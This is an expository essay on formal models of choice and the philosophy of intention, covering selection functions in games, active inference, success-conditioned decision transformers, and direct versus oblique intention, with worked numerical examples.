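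The ratings assume that the committee member can compare every pair of candidates. Suppose instead that she prefers Ben to Dev but can't compare Cho with either. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Sen's version of maximising requires only that the chosen option isn't known to be worse than another available one. On the first map, this rule accepts the votes for Ben and Cho and rejects the two that lead to Dev. A single number for each candidate can't represent her preferences, because numbers would rank Cho against the others.

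### Rules that depend on how outcomes arise

The two maps have the same possible winners, Ben, Cho and Dev, and differ only in which vote leads to which winner. Hedges and colleagues call a quantifier context-independent if the wanted outcomes depend only on which outcomes are possible. Maximising, satisficing and second best are all context-independent. On both maps, the wanted outcome is a win by Ben under maximising, a win by Ben or Cho under satisficing, and a win by Cho under second best.

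The other two rules are context-dependent. A win by Cho beats the default on the first map, where voting for Ana leads to a win by Dev, but not on the second, where voting for Ana leads to a win by Cho. Under the fixed-point rule, a win by Ben is a wanted outcome only on the second map, where the voter can bring it about by voting for him.

The fixed-point rule can also accept one action and reject another that has the same outcome. On the first map, voting for Ana and voting for Dev both make Dev the winner, but only the vote for Dev is acceptable. A list of acceptable winners can't express this, because it would have to accept both votes or neither. For the default rule, such a list is enough once we know the map, because the rule accepts every vote that leads to a winner on the list.

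This difference affects which results count as stable in a game. Suppose three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority, and each wants to have voted for the winner. If two vote for A and one for B, A wins. The third judge can't change the result, so A would also have won if he had voted for A. A test that looks only at outcomes therefore counts him as satisfied, although he voted for B. Hedges and colleagues found that all eight combinations of votes pass this test, but only the two unanimous ones pass a test of the votes themselves. They write that they noticed the difference only after a program checked every combination.

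An agent can also care about how outcomes arise for more ordinary reasons. One of their examples is a driver who likes three beaches equally and heads for the one with the most highways leading to it, to avoid getting stuck in traffic.

### Why a choice rule must ignore information

A rule that returns one action must sometimes return the same action for different predictions. Suppose the commuter predicts only whether each of her three options will be on time or late. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible prediction maps but only three actions. If the rule chose each action for at most two maps, it would cover only six, so it must choose at least one action for three or more maps.

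For example, she might take the first option on the list of train, bus and bicycle that she predicts will be on time, or the train if she predicts all three will be late. Under this rule, she takes the train for five of the eight maps, the bus for two and the bicycle for one. If she predicts the train will be on time, her other two predictions don't affect her choice. Someone who sees her board the train can therefore rule out three maps but can't tell which of the other five she had in mind.

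With n actions and m outcomes there are mⁿ maps, which is more than n whenever m is at least 2, so a rule that returns one action must give the same answer for some different maps. A rule that returns sets can avoid this when there are only two outcomes. Three actions have eight subsets, so a rule that lists every on-time option gives a different answer for each of the eight maps. But if she also predicts "early" arrivals, there are 27 maps and still only eight subsets, and she can take only one option in the end.

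Garrabrant reaches the same conclusion in *(A → B) → A* from a theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere, and describes the step from predictions to action as "lossy". For the commuter, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a rule returned a different action for every prediction map. We could then use each action as a label for the map that produces it, and every map would have a label.
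2. Build a new map, d. For the train, d predicts the opposite of what the map labelled "train" predicts for the train. For the bus, it predicts the opposite of what the map labelled "bus" predicts for the bus, and likewise for the bicycle. If an action isn't the label of any map, d can predict anything for it.
3. The map d differs from every labelled map in at least one place, so it has no label. This contradicts step 1.

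The argument works because swapping "on time" and "late" leaves neither unchanged. Lawvere's theorem is more general. If actions could label every map in this way, every function from outcomes to outcomes would have a fixed point. For ordinary sets, that is true only when there is exactly one outcome. The argument also covers infinite sets of actions, where simple counting doesn't work.

Garrabrant welcomed the loss of information because he had in mind two agents who each choose based on what the other will do. Their choices form a loop, and he argued that the loop makes sense only if some information is lost. In the comments, a reader objected that the theorem is too weak to be useful, since it is no surprise that two functions can have their maximum in the same place. The objection is largely right, because the result holds for a rule that always picks the train as well as for a careful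 planner, so it can't explain what makes something an agent. It also doesn't identify which information a rule ignores. It does show that an agent's full predictions can't be inferred from a single choice.

Another comment notes that no choice rule can work for every set of actions and outcomes without any information about them. A program given only a function from a set of actions A to a set of outcomes B has no action to return. If it is also given one action, it can always return that one. To do better, it needs more information about the actions or outcomes, such as a ranking of the outcomes based on what the agent wants.

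### Combining the rules of two players

In a game where one player moves first and the other replies, the outcome of the first move depends on the reply, so the first player needs the second player's choice rule to predict that outcome. Escardó and Oliva define a product of two selection functions that uses the second player's rule to make the first player's predictions. Let p(x, y) be the outcome when the first player plays x and the second plays y, and let k₁ and k₂ be their choice rules.

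1. For each first move x, work out the reply b(x) by applying k₂ to the map that takes each y to p(x, y).
2. This gives the first player a prediction map, f₁(x) = p(x, b(x)).
3. Apply k₁ to f₁ to get the first move, a.
4. The product returns the pair of moves (a, b(a)).

In this example game, the first player chooses L or R, the second sees this and chooses l or r, and each maximises their own payoff. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

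| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| R | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |

After L, the second player gets 1 from l and 2 from r, so b(L) = r. After R, the second player gets 2 from l and 0 from r, so b(R) = l. The first player's predicted payoffs are therefore 0 for L and 2 for R. The first player picks R, the second replies l, and both get 2.

The first player would prefer the 3 in the top left corner but can't get it, because the second player won't reply to L with l. Only two of the four outcomes in the table can result from the first player's move.

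Working from the last move to the first is called backward induction. Repeating the product extends it to any finite number of rounds. Escardó and Oliva prove that if every player maximises their own payoff, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The second player's strategy here is the whole plan "r after L, l after R". If the second player instead planned to play l after either move, the first player would gain by switching to L.

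The order of play matters too. If both players moved at the same time, then in every cell of the table one of them would want to change their move. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) combines set-valued rules with a different operation, the Nash product. For simultaneous moves, it keeps the pairs in which each player's rule accepts their own move given the other's, and this game has no such pairs.

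Each player can have a different selection function, and it doesn't have to maximise. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (2022) gives the example of chess, where the outcomes can be −1, 0 and 1, with one player maximising and the other minimising. The legal moves in chess depend on earlier moves, and Escardó and Oliva give a version of the product of selection functions for such games. They also use the product to find the shortest path through a network, although it is slower than the standard method.

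The first player's predictions are only as good as their model of the second player's rule. Suppose the second player in fact maximises the sum of the two payoffs, and so replies l to either move. The first player, still expecting a selfish reply, picks R and gets 2, as predicted, but L would have given them 3. Their disappointment is zero but their regret is 1, and they cannot discover the mistake from the game as played.

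### Whether every choice rule is really maximisation

Economists can object to this catalogue of rules because we can describe nearly all these agents as maximising some utility function. For any rule and prediction map, we can give each action a utility of 1 if the rule accepts it and 0 if not. An agent who maximises this utility behaves exactly as the rule prescribes. Hedges and colleagues accept the point and prove a version of it for games. They give each player a payoff of 1 when the player's rule accepts their move, given what the others do, and 0 otherwise. The Nash equilibria of the new game are then exactly the combinations of moves in which every player's rule accepts their own move.

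Hedges and colleagues reply that the modeller must first apply the rule to fill in the payoffs, and do so again for every new game. The payoffs also no longer depend only on the original outcomes. In the contest with three judges, a judge who wants to back the winner gets 1 for one vote and 0 for the other even when the same contestant wins. They add that a redescription can match an agent's choices and still be wrong about what causes them.

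The strength of this reply depends on the rule. The satisficing committee member needs only a new utility function over the same outcomes, with 1 for any winner she rates at 5 or more and 0 for the rest. The fixed-point voter needs richer outcomes that record her vote as well as the winner, with a utility of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This change is made once and gives the right answer for every prediction map. When no vote can match the winner, all her votes have utility 0 and she is indifferent, as the completed rule requires. For her, the complaint about recalculating payoffs is therefore weak when she decides alone. In a game, the richer outcomes would still change the description for all the players to suit one of them.

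For the second-best rule, even recording the action isn't enough. If wine A costs $10, wine B costs $20 and wine C costs $5, the diner orders A, the second most expensive, so A at $10 must have a higher utility than B at $20. If the price of C rises to $30, the diner orders B, so B at $20 must have a higher utility than A at $10. A utility function can meet both conditions only if the utility of a bottle also depends on the prices of the others, so each outcome has to include the whole menu.

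In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) propose a measure of how strained such an explanation is. They consider someone who chooses from various subsets of N options, and count the fewest rankings needed for each choice to be the best available option on at least one of them. An ordinary maximiser's choices need one ranking. Always choosing the second best needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is two for four options and ten for a thousand. No pattern of choices needs more than N − 1 rankings, and as N grows, almost all patterns need that many. Enough rankings can explain any behaviour, so Kalai and colleagues regard an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it uses.

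However, a richer description is sometimes more accurate. Kalai and colleagues discuss restaurant customers who order the second-cheapest wine because they believe the cheapest is undrinkable, and Sen's example of a tea party guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the guest is worried about looking greedy, looking greedy is one of the outcomes she cares about, and a model that leaves it out is incomplete. Once we include it, a single ranking explains her choices.

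Other additions are harder to defend. Someone who refuses to earn money dishonestly behaves as if dishonest money were worth less to them. Sen, quoted by Hedges and colleagues, says that such a preference "need not have any intuitive plausibility". The person may value the money as much as anyone and still refuse to earn it dishonestly.

The objection is therefore mathematically correct, but we learn little from it about a particular agent, because if a utility function may depend on the whole situation, one exists for every rule, including absurd ones. To find out what an agent is trying to achieve, we need to know whether it cares about the features we add to the outcomes. The worried guest wants a large slice that she can take without embarrassment, but a guest who takes the second-largest slice out of habit would choose the same piece from the same plate.

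## Aiming at an outcome and expecting it

An agent's choice rule and prediction map don't determine what it is trying to achieve. One commenter on Garrabrant's post proposed that the outcome an agent aims for is f(k(f)), the outcome it predicts. This fits the commuter, but not a basketball player who throws from the halfway line as time runs out, because the player is trying to score but expects to miss.

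Suppose she thinks the throw has a 3% chance of going in, and nothing else she could do has any chance of scoring. If f returns the most likely outcome of each action, f(throw) is a miss. According to the proposal, she is therefore aiming to miss, and a miss would count as success.

We could instead let f return probabilities, so that f(throw) is a 3% chance of scoring and a 97% chance of missing. Her aim is still to score, rather than to have a 3% chance of scoring. She has that chance as soon as the ball leaves her hand, and if the ball then misses, she has failed to do what she was trying to do. Scoring is one of the possible outcomes in the prediction, and it is her aim because she chose to throw as the action most likely to produce a basket, not because of how probable it is.

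### Trying without expecting to succeed

Davidson used the example of the man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies to argue against the view that people always know what they are doing intentionally. His second example was a man who writes a will to provide for his children but doubts until his death that it will work. He thought intentions for the future were no different, although he held that people can't intend what they believe to be impossible.

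A common reply is that the man with the carbon paper intends only to try to make ten copies. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether someone who tries and fails has really acted as he intended. If the man intended only to try, he has done everything he intended even if the tenth sheet is blank. That is hard to accept for the same reason it is hard to accept that the basketball player aims at a 3% chance.

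*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes a person who has two aims and knows that he can't achieve both. A skilled player has to steer a missile into a target in a difficult video game. He doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. He then plays two such games at once, one with each hand. Finally, he learns that he can't hit both targets, because the games are linked and shut down if both missiles are about to hit. He still plays both, because hitting either target earns a reward.

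To see why this is sensible, suppose that without the link, each missile would have an independent 30% chance of hitting its target.

| Strategy | Hits target 1 | Hits target 2 | Hits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the first game only | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Play both games | 21% | 21% | 58% |

Playing both raises his chance of a reward from 30% to 42%, even though the machines will shut down 9% of the time. He is trying to hit target 1 and also trying to hit target 2, but unlike the basketball player, whose aim was one of her predicted outcomes, he has a prediction map that can't return any outcome with both hits.

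Bratman uses the case against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the player hits target 1. He does so intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he intended to hit that too.
4. He knows that he can't hit both. Intending both would be irrational, because intentions are parts of plans, and a person should be able to carry out the whole plan if his beliefs are true.
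5. But he isn't being irrational, so the Simple View is false.

A defender of the Simple View might say that the player intentionally hits only "one of the two targets". Bratman agrees that this would correctly describe someone who fires a single shot at two targets standing close together. But the video game player tries to hit each target separately, adjusts each attempt by watching that target, and stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit it. The defender might also say that the reward gives the player a good reason to have both intentions even though they conflict. Bratman replies that the player can pursue the reward just as well by trying for each target without intending to hit each.

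According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's account includes too many states that resemble intention. One alternative is to keep the Simple View and allow good reasons to outweigh the demand for consistency. Another is to give the player a partial intention to hit each target, much as someone can partly believe something. The disagreement is largely about which states should be called "intentions". All of these views are compatible with the player aiming at each target, and we need those aims to explain why he steers each missile as he does. But Bratman distinguishes aiming at something from intending it, so treating "aimed-for" and "intended" as synonyms follows ordinary usage but not his.

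### Whether intending involves believing

Many philosophers hold that intention involves belief, a view that comes mainly from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. She argued that people who are doing something intentionally know, without observing themselves, that they are doing it. Someone who is sawing a plank on purpose can say straight away that she is sawing it and why. Anscombe's followers call this practical knowledge.

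Paul Grice pointed out that it sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go". If intending to go includes believing that one will go, the remark sounds odd because the speaker expresses a belief and then takes it back. Davidson thought such a remark could be accurate but misleading. On his view, a person who intends to do something assumes that certain things won't get in the way, but "if nothing prevents me" isn't part of what the person intends.

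In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark sorts the main positions by how closely they tie intention to belief. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya identify an intention with a belief about what one will do. Bratman and Sarah Paul identify an intention with a motivating attitude that one can have without that belief. Clark defends a middle position, in which anyone who intends to do something believes she will do it, but the intention is not itself that belief.

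These positions concern beliefs about what one will do, which can mean either an action or its result. The basketball player can be certain that she will throw and still doubt that she will score. In the notation, her belief about throwing concerns k(f), and her belief about scoring concerns f(k(f)). A philosopher can therefore hold that intending an action involves believing one will perform it, and still allow people to aim at results they don't expect. *Towards a convincing account of intention* (Conradie, 2014) requires only the belief that one will try.

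An example from Bratman casts doubt even on the claim that intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. A cyclist plans to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he is absent-minded, especially on his bicycle. Because he may well forget, he believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. Saying that he only intends to try doesn't solve the problem, because if he forgets, he won't try either.

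Requiring a weaker belief creates a different problem. Suppose intending to do something means being motivated to do it and thinking one is more likely than not to do it. Someone might give herself a 70% chance of finishing a report today and, independently, a 70% chance of getting to the gym. She could then intend to do each, but she couldn't intend to do both, because the chance of doing both is only 49%. Bratman objects that this would stop reasonable intentions from combining into reasonable plans.

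Velleman treats intentions as a kind of belief. In his early work, he described them as "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment". On his account, a person expects to do something, has a general desire to know what she is doing, and satisfies that desire by doing what she expects. Bratman objected that this desire would also motivate people to do things they expect to do but don't intend. For example, someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word would be motivated to do so.

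The theory also has to explain what entitles people to such beliefs. Before someone decides to go to a concert, she may have little evidence that she will go, so her decision seems to turn a wish into a belief. Grice called this "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman argues that forming the belief gives her good grounds for it, provided she knows what she intends and knows that her intentions are usually effective. Critics compare this to someone who believes he can leap a chasm because he knows that believing it would get him across. Setiya argues that people may form such beliefs without prior evidence when they know how to perform the action.

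Grice's objection is much weaker for simple actions than for results. A person who decides to raise her arm has good reason to think that she will, but the basketball player's decision to throw gives her very little reason to think that she will score. Setiya has also suggested a weaker link, in which forming an intention makes people more confident than they would otherwise be. This holds even for the long shot, since deciding to throw raises the player's chance of scoring from zero to 3%.

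Stathopoulos's *Knowing Achievements* defends Anscombe's original claim against the carbon-copy case. An achievement, in the paper's sense, is something a person can be doing only if she will end up having done it, such as winning a race or outliving an enemy. If making ten copies is an achievement, the man can't know that he is doing it unless he knows that he will succeed. Stathopoulos suggests two replies. Perhaps nobody does achievements intentionally, and the man is intentionally doing only something that may result in ten copies. Or perhaps anyone who is doing an achievement intentionally knows that she will succeed. In that case, if the man doesn't know that he will succeed, he isn't making ten copies intentionally, just as a lottery player isn't winning intentionally.

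The comparison with a lottery seems weak, because the man's success depends on how hard he presses, while a lottery player's doesn't depend on skill. Shepherd and Carter, in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, also think control is what matters, and they use a new case built around control to argue against any strong version of the knowledge requirement. The first way out is more promising as a defence of Anscombe, but f(k(f)) still fails as an account of aims. Even if pressing hard is all the man does intentionally, he does it in order to get ten copies, and he doesn't expect to get them.

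### Two directions of fit

Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists might contain the same words. But if both have "butter" on them and the man has picked up margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the man should change what is in the basket.

Philosophers describe this as a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, so a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken. Desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit, so a mismatch means that the person hasn't yet got what she wants, and doesn't show that she was wrong about the facts. Anscombe made a similar point about people who fail to do what they intend without being wrong about the means or the situation, calling this a mistake "of performance" and not of judgement.

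In a model of choice, the prediction map has the first direction of fit and the aim has the second. When the basketball player misses, her prediction is right but her aim is unfulfilled. When she scores, her aim is fulfilled even though the more likely result didn't happen. A throw can therefore match her prediction without fulfilling her aim, or the reverse, so the two can't be the same thing.

The argument from direction of fit doesn't refute Velleman, because an intention might be a belief that also makes itself true. Davidson thought a different argument was stronger. A sailor who sees a squall coming decides to reduce sail, because otherwise the boat may capsize. The squall is a good reason to intend to reduce sail, but it isn't in itself evidence that she will. To treat it as evidence, we would have to add that she has noticed it, wants to stay afloat and tends to act on such wants.

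### Active inference and preferred predictions

Some formal models nevertheless represent an agent's goals in the same form as its predictions. The best known is active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. It starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When the input doesn't match the prediction, the agent can either revise the prediction or act to change the input. For example, someone whose model predicts warmth but who feels cold can put on a coat. The prediction of warmth works as a goal because the person acts to make it true rather than revising it.

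To choose between actions, the agent calculates each one's expected free energy and favours the lowest. In its common form, this quantity has two parts:

Expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the outcomes predicted for an action are from the preferred ones. Let q be the probability that the agent predicts for an outcome if it performs the action, and let p be the probability of that outcome in the agent's preferences. Then:

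risk = sum over outcomes of q × ln(q / p)

Risk is zero when the two sets of probabilities match exactly, and positive otherwise. Mathematicians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the true state of the world. For each state, we take the entropy of the possible observations, which is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. We then average over the states the action might lead to. A perfectly reliable gauge adds no ambiguity, while a gauge with two readings that are equally likely in every state adds about 0.693.

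Suppose an agent can either succeed or fail, and it observes the result perfectly, so ambiguity is zero for every action. Its preferences are 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure. The last column uses preferences of 0.999 and 0.001 instead.

| Action | Predicted success | Predicted failure | Risk with preferences 0.9 and 0.1 | Risk with preferences 0.999 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.311 | 2.091 |
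| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.882 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.001 |

For action 2 with the milder preferences, the calculation is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1), which is −0.094 + 0.139, or about 0.044. Action 2 therefore beats action 3, even though action 3 is certain to succeed. With the sharper preferences, action 3 beats action 2 by a wide margin. Action 3 becomes the better choice when the preferred probability of success rises above about 0.924.

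This happens because risk depends on entropy as well as expected utility. If we treat ln p as the utility of an outcome, an action's risk is minus its expected utility, minus the entropy of its predicted outcomes. With the milder preferences, action 2 has an expected utility of −0.545 and action 3 has −0.105, so an agent that maximised expected utility would choose action 3. But action 2's outcomes have an entropy of 0.500 and action 3's have none, and this difference is enough to give action 2 the lower risk.

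A preference of 0.9 therefore expresses both a strong preference for success and a target for how often the agent should succeed, and certain success overshoots that target. Sharper preferences shrink this effect without removing it. With preferences of 0.999 for success and 0.001 for failure, an action that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a risk of zero and still beats certain success. With preferences of 1 and 0, every action that might fail has infinite risk, so the agent can no longer prefer a 3% chance of scoring to a 1% chance.

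The ambiguity term can also change the choice. Under the milder preferences, if action 2 leaves the agent relying on a gauge that is wrong 2% of the time, and the predicted probabilities of its readings are still 0.8 and 0.2, the term adds about 0.098 to that action's score. The total is then 0.142, and the agent again chooses certain success. Such an agent may give up a close match with its preferences for an action whose results it can observe more clearly.

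Active inference can easily represent a long shot. Suppose a player's preferences are 0.9 for scoring and 0.1 for missing. A throw with a 3% chance of scoring has a risk of 2.10, and not throwing has a risk of 2.30, so she throws. Her prediction is represented by q and her aim by p. Both can be called predictions, but they are distinct, and the formula works only because they can differ.

### Choosing by conditioning on success

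A more direct way to turn predictions into choices is to suppose that the goal will be achieved and ask which action the agent most likely took. A comment beneath Ngo (2026), *On Goal-Models*, gives the example of decision transformers, machine-learning systems that learn to predict what players do from records of play, for example in Atari games. To use such a system as an agent, we condition it on the player eventually winning and sample an action from its predictions. The commenter reports that this takes little compute and works fairly well, without any utility function.

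The probability of choosing an action follows from Bayes' rule:

P(action given success) = P(action) × P(success given action) / P(success)

Suppose players in the records take a habitual action 90% of the time and succeed in half of those cases. They take a better action only 10% of the time but succeed in 90% of those cases.

| Action | Prior probability | Chance of success | Product | Probability given success |
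|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Better | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Supposing success raises the probability of the better action from 0.10 to 0.17, which isn't enough to overcome the agent's habit, so it still takes the worse action about five times out of six. One fault the commenter lists is that the method doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to the goal. Even with equal priors, the better action would have a probability of 0.64, so an agent that samples would still choose the worse one more than a third of the time.

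We can make the goal more demanding by supposing that the same action succeeds several times in a row. For four independent successes, the products are 0.9 × 0.5⁴ = 0.056 and 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066, so the better action becomes the more likely choice, with a probability of 0.54. Taking the action with the highest chance of success, regardless of habit, avoids the problem, but it brings back an ordinary choice rule that compares actions by their predicted results.

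The commenter also notes that such systems do not model causality. Suppose the records show people with mild illnesses staying at home and people with severe ones going to hospital. Those who stay at home recover more often, so a system that chooses an action by assuming recovery will favour staying at home, even for a patient whom hospital treatment would help. Evidential and causal decision theory differ over the same distinction between actions that indicate an outcome and actions that promote it.

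Conditioning on success also relies on predictions about later choices. Suppose that one opening move wins if the player picks the right follow-up out of ten, while another wins half the time whatever comes next. A good planner takes the first move and then the right follow-up. But if players in the records chose follow-ups at random, the first move's predicted chance of success is only 10%, so it looks much worse than the second. According to the comment, fully correcting this amounts to searching the tree of possible future moves, which can take a lot of computation.

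### Whether goals written as predictions invite wishful thinking

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI and the theory of agents, suggests that we describe agents as having goal-models instead of utility functions. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo takes the idea from predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference, and says his proposal is still "inchoate". One attraction of goal-models is that we can talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, and about moving from one towards the other.

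Ngo's example is an architect who wants to build a great cathedral. She has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but she may have no meaningful way to score a cathedral that falls short, or to choose between gambles on flawed ones. She works by repeatedly correcting whatever departs from her vision, as a rocket corrects its course towards a target. Ngo accepts that this works best close to the goal. Someone further away, such as a school student who wants to run a large company, first has to choose between plans based on how likely they are to succeed.

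That concession matters for long shots. An agent that is only correcting its course doesn't need to know how bad it would be to miss, but someone deciding whether to attempt something that will probably fail has to weigh the likely failure against the safer alternatives.

The March 2026 essay, which warned against treating disliked futures as improbable, links to Ngo's post. The essay recommends imagining the future with as little bias as possible, then choosing only the present step and leaving later ones to one's better-informed future self.

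A formal model treats disliked futures as improbable only if its preferences can alter its forecasts. In the formula for risk, they can't. Changing p from 0.9 to 0.999 changes the ranking of the three actions but none of the predicted probabilities. The calculation therefore involves no wishful thinking, although the word "prediction" makes it sound as if it does.

Conditioning on success is more dangerous, because supposing success also changes the probabilities of things outside the agent's control. Suppose a courier can deliver a parcel by van or bicycle, and the road is equally likely to be clear or jammed. The van will arrive on time only if the road is clear, so it has a 50% chance. The bicycle is the better choice, with a 60% chance whether or not the road is clear. Suppose also that the courier starts out equally likely to take either.

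If he supposes that the parcel arrives on time, the probability of a clear road rises from 50% to 73%, since the van could have succeeded only on a clear road. This does no harm if he uses the supposition only to choose a vehicle, because it still favours the bicycle, by 55% to 45%. But if he keeps the 73% as his forecast for the road, when the actual chance is still 50%, he wrongly gives the van a 73% chance of arriving on time against the bicycle's 60%, and he takes the van.

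Ngo describes something similar in people. We think of ourselves as good, successful or loved, choose goals and plans that fit this picture, and look away from evidence against it. The self-image acts as a goal because we adjust our lives to match it, but we also treat it as a belief about what we are like. We can then make the same mistake as the courier, who kept a supposition as a forecast.

But it is difficult to keep the two completely separate in a large project. Someone planning a long article can't consider every possible text, so she decides on one part at a time, and for each decision she has to predict how she will make the others. To decide which readers to write for, she has to predict whether she will include a certain argument, and to decide whether to include it, she has to predict which readers she will write for. She can still avoid the courier's mistake if she predicts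 what she is likely to write, not what she would most like to have written.

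## Foreseen consequences that are not intended

People expect many consequences of their actions that they don't intend. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* (2023), describe Carol, who intends to get drunk and is certain that a hangover will follow. The hangover is a side effect that she foresees but doesn't intend. She also believes that she can't get drunk without buying alcohol, and she does intend to buy it. She expects both the purchase and the hangover, so her expectations can't explain why she intends only the purchase.

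### Giving outcomes parts

In the simplest models of choice, an outcome is a single point with a utility attached. Such a model can show that Carol prefers "drunk tonight and hungover tomorrow" to "sober tonight and well tomorrow", but not that the drinking is what attracts her. To express her aim, a model needs to divide outcomes into separate facts and record which of them are her reasons and how the facts lead to one another.

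*Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) picks out part of an outcome by treating an intention as a set of outcomes. The intention to attend a Bob Dylan concert is the set of all outcomes in which the agent attends one, and the intention to see him in Paris is the subset in which she is also in Paris. The model lists the agent's intended sets alongside her actions, probabilities and payoffs. Carol's evening belongs both to the set of outcomes in which she gets drunk and to the set in which she has a hangover, but the model lists only the first set as intended.

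Van Hees and Roy also require the agent to have a plan that guarantees what she intends. Suppose her best plan pays 100 or 200, depending on a coin toss. She can intend to get at least 100, but not to get 200. By this standard the basketball player doesn't intend to score, so the list leaves out some things people aim at.

A causal model can show how the parts of an outcome are connected. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, uses an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that the people on board will die. In simplified form, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations are:

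- Explosion = Bomb × Bomb works
- Payout = Explosion × Insurer pays
- Deaths = Explosion × Explosion is fatal

The explosion is a means because it lies on the path from the bomb to the payout, while the deaths are a side effect because they lie on a separate branch. But the same equations would fit an owner who wanted to murder a passenger and had no interest in the money, in which case the payout would be the side effect. The model therefore has to identify the goal as well as the causal links. Some definitions are meant to identify the goal by changing an action's consequences and checking whether the agent would still choose it.

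### Direct and oblique intention

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished directly intentional consequences from obliquely intentional ones in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but the prospect of it did not help cause the act. Bentham also called consequences ultimately intentional if people want them for their own sake, and mediately intentional if people want them only for what they lead to.

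He illustrated these terms with the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting:

| Tyrrel's state of mind | The king's death |
|---|---|
| He doesn't think of the king's death, or sees no danger of it | Unintentional |
| He aims at a stag, but sees that he is as likely to kill the king | Obliquely intentional |
| He wants to rob the king's body | Directly and mediately intentional |
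| He hates the king and wants him dead | Directly and ultimately intentional |

Henry Sidgwick proposed a broader use of "intention" in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He thought that in exact moral or legal discussion the word should cover every consequence that the agent foresees as certain or probable, so Carol would intend her hangover. His reason was that people can't escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by saying that they didn't desire it.

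English law partly agrees with Sidgwick. According to Ashton, a jury in a murder case may infer intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. The plane's owner can therefore be guilty of murder. This test is stricter than Bentham's, which covers Tyrrel even though he knew only that he was as likely to hit the king as the stag.

An unreliable bomb makes the test harder to apply. Suppose the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, and an explosion would certainly kill everyone on board and produce the payout. The probability of deaths is then only 0.015. However, a definition drafted by the Law Commission asks what would happen if the defendant succeeded in his purpose:

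P(deaths given payout) = 0.015 / 0.015 = 1

Ashton's formal definition counts a side effect as obliquely intended if either probability is above a chosen threshold, so the owner cannot use the bomb's poor quality as an excuse. Ashton acknowledges that the definition also has an odd result. If the owner's only alternative was to go shopping, he obliquely intends not to go shopping.

Sidgwick's argument is a good reason to hold people responsible for what they foresee, but the law can do that without assuming that they aim at it. If we extend the word "intention" to say that Carol intends both the purchase and the hangover, we need another word to explain why she would look for another shop if the first were closed, but wouldn't look for another way to get a hangover if the drink didn't give her one.

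Elizabeth Anscombe, who criticised Sidgwick's definition, used the question "Why?" to find out what a person intends. In *Intention*, a man is pumping water into a house, and someone has poisoned the water. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is working the pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is filling the house's water tank. If he knows about the poison and goes on to say that he is filling the tank to kill the people inside, he is poisoning them intentionally. Each answer gives the purpose of the action before it, so together the answers show how his means lead to his end.

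Anscombe also considered a man who knows about the poison but says that he is only doing his usual job for his usual pay. If this is true, he does not intend to poison the people, although he may still be guilty of a terrible wrong. She did not think that he could make it true just by telling himself so. The claim also has to fit what he is doing, and it wouldn't if he had gone beyond his usual job to help the poisoner.

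### The terror bomber and the strategic bomber

The doctrine of double effect gives the distinction moral weight. This principle of Catholic moral philosophy, which goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, concerns actions with a good effect and a foreseen bad one. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* lists four conditions for such an action to be permissible:

- The end is morally justified.
- The means are morally justified.
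- The agent doesn't intend the bad effect.
- The good effect is large enough to justify the bad one.

In Bratman's version of the standard example, two pilots want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that this will destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a great deal and has decided that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs the deaths. Both pilots expect to kill the children and to weaken the enemy by the same amount. The deaths are a means for Terror Bomber but a side effect for Strategic Bomber.

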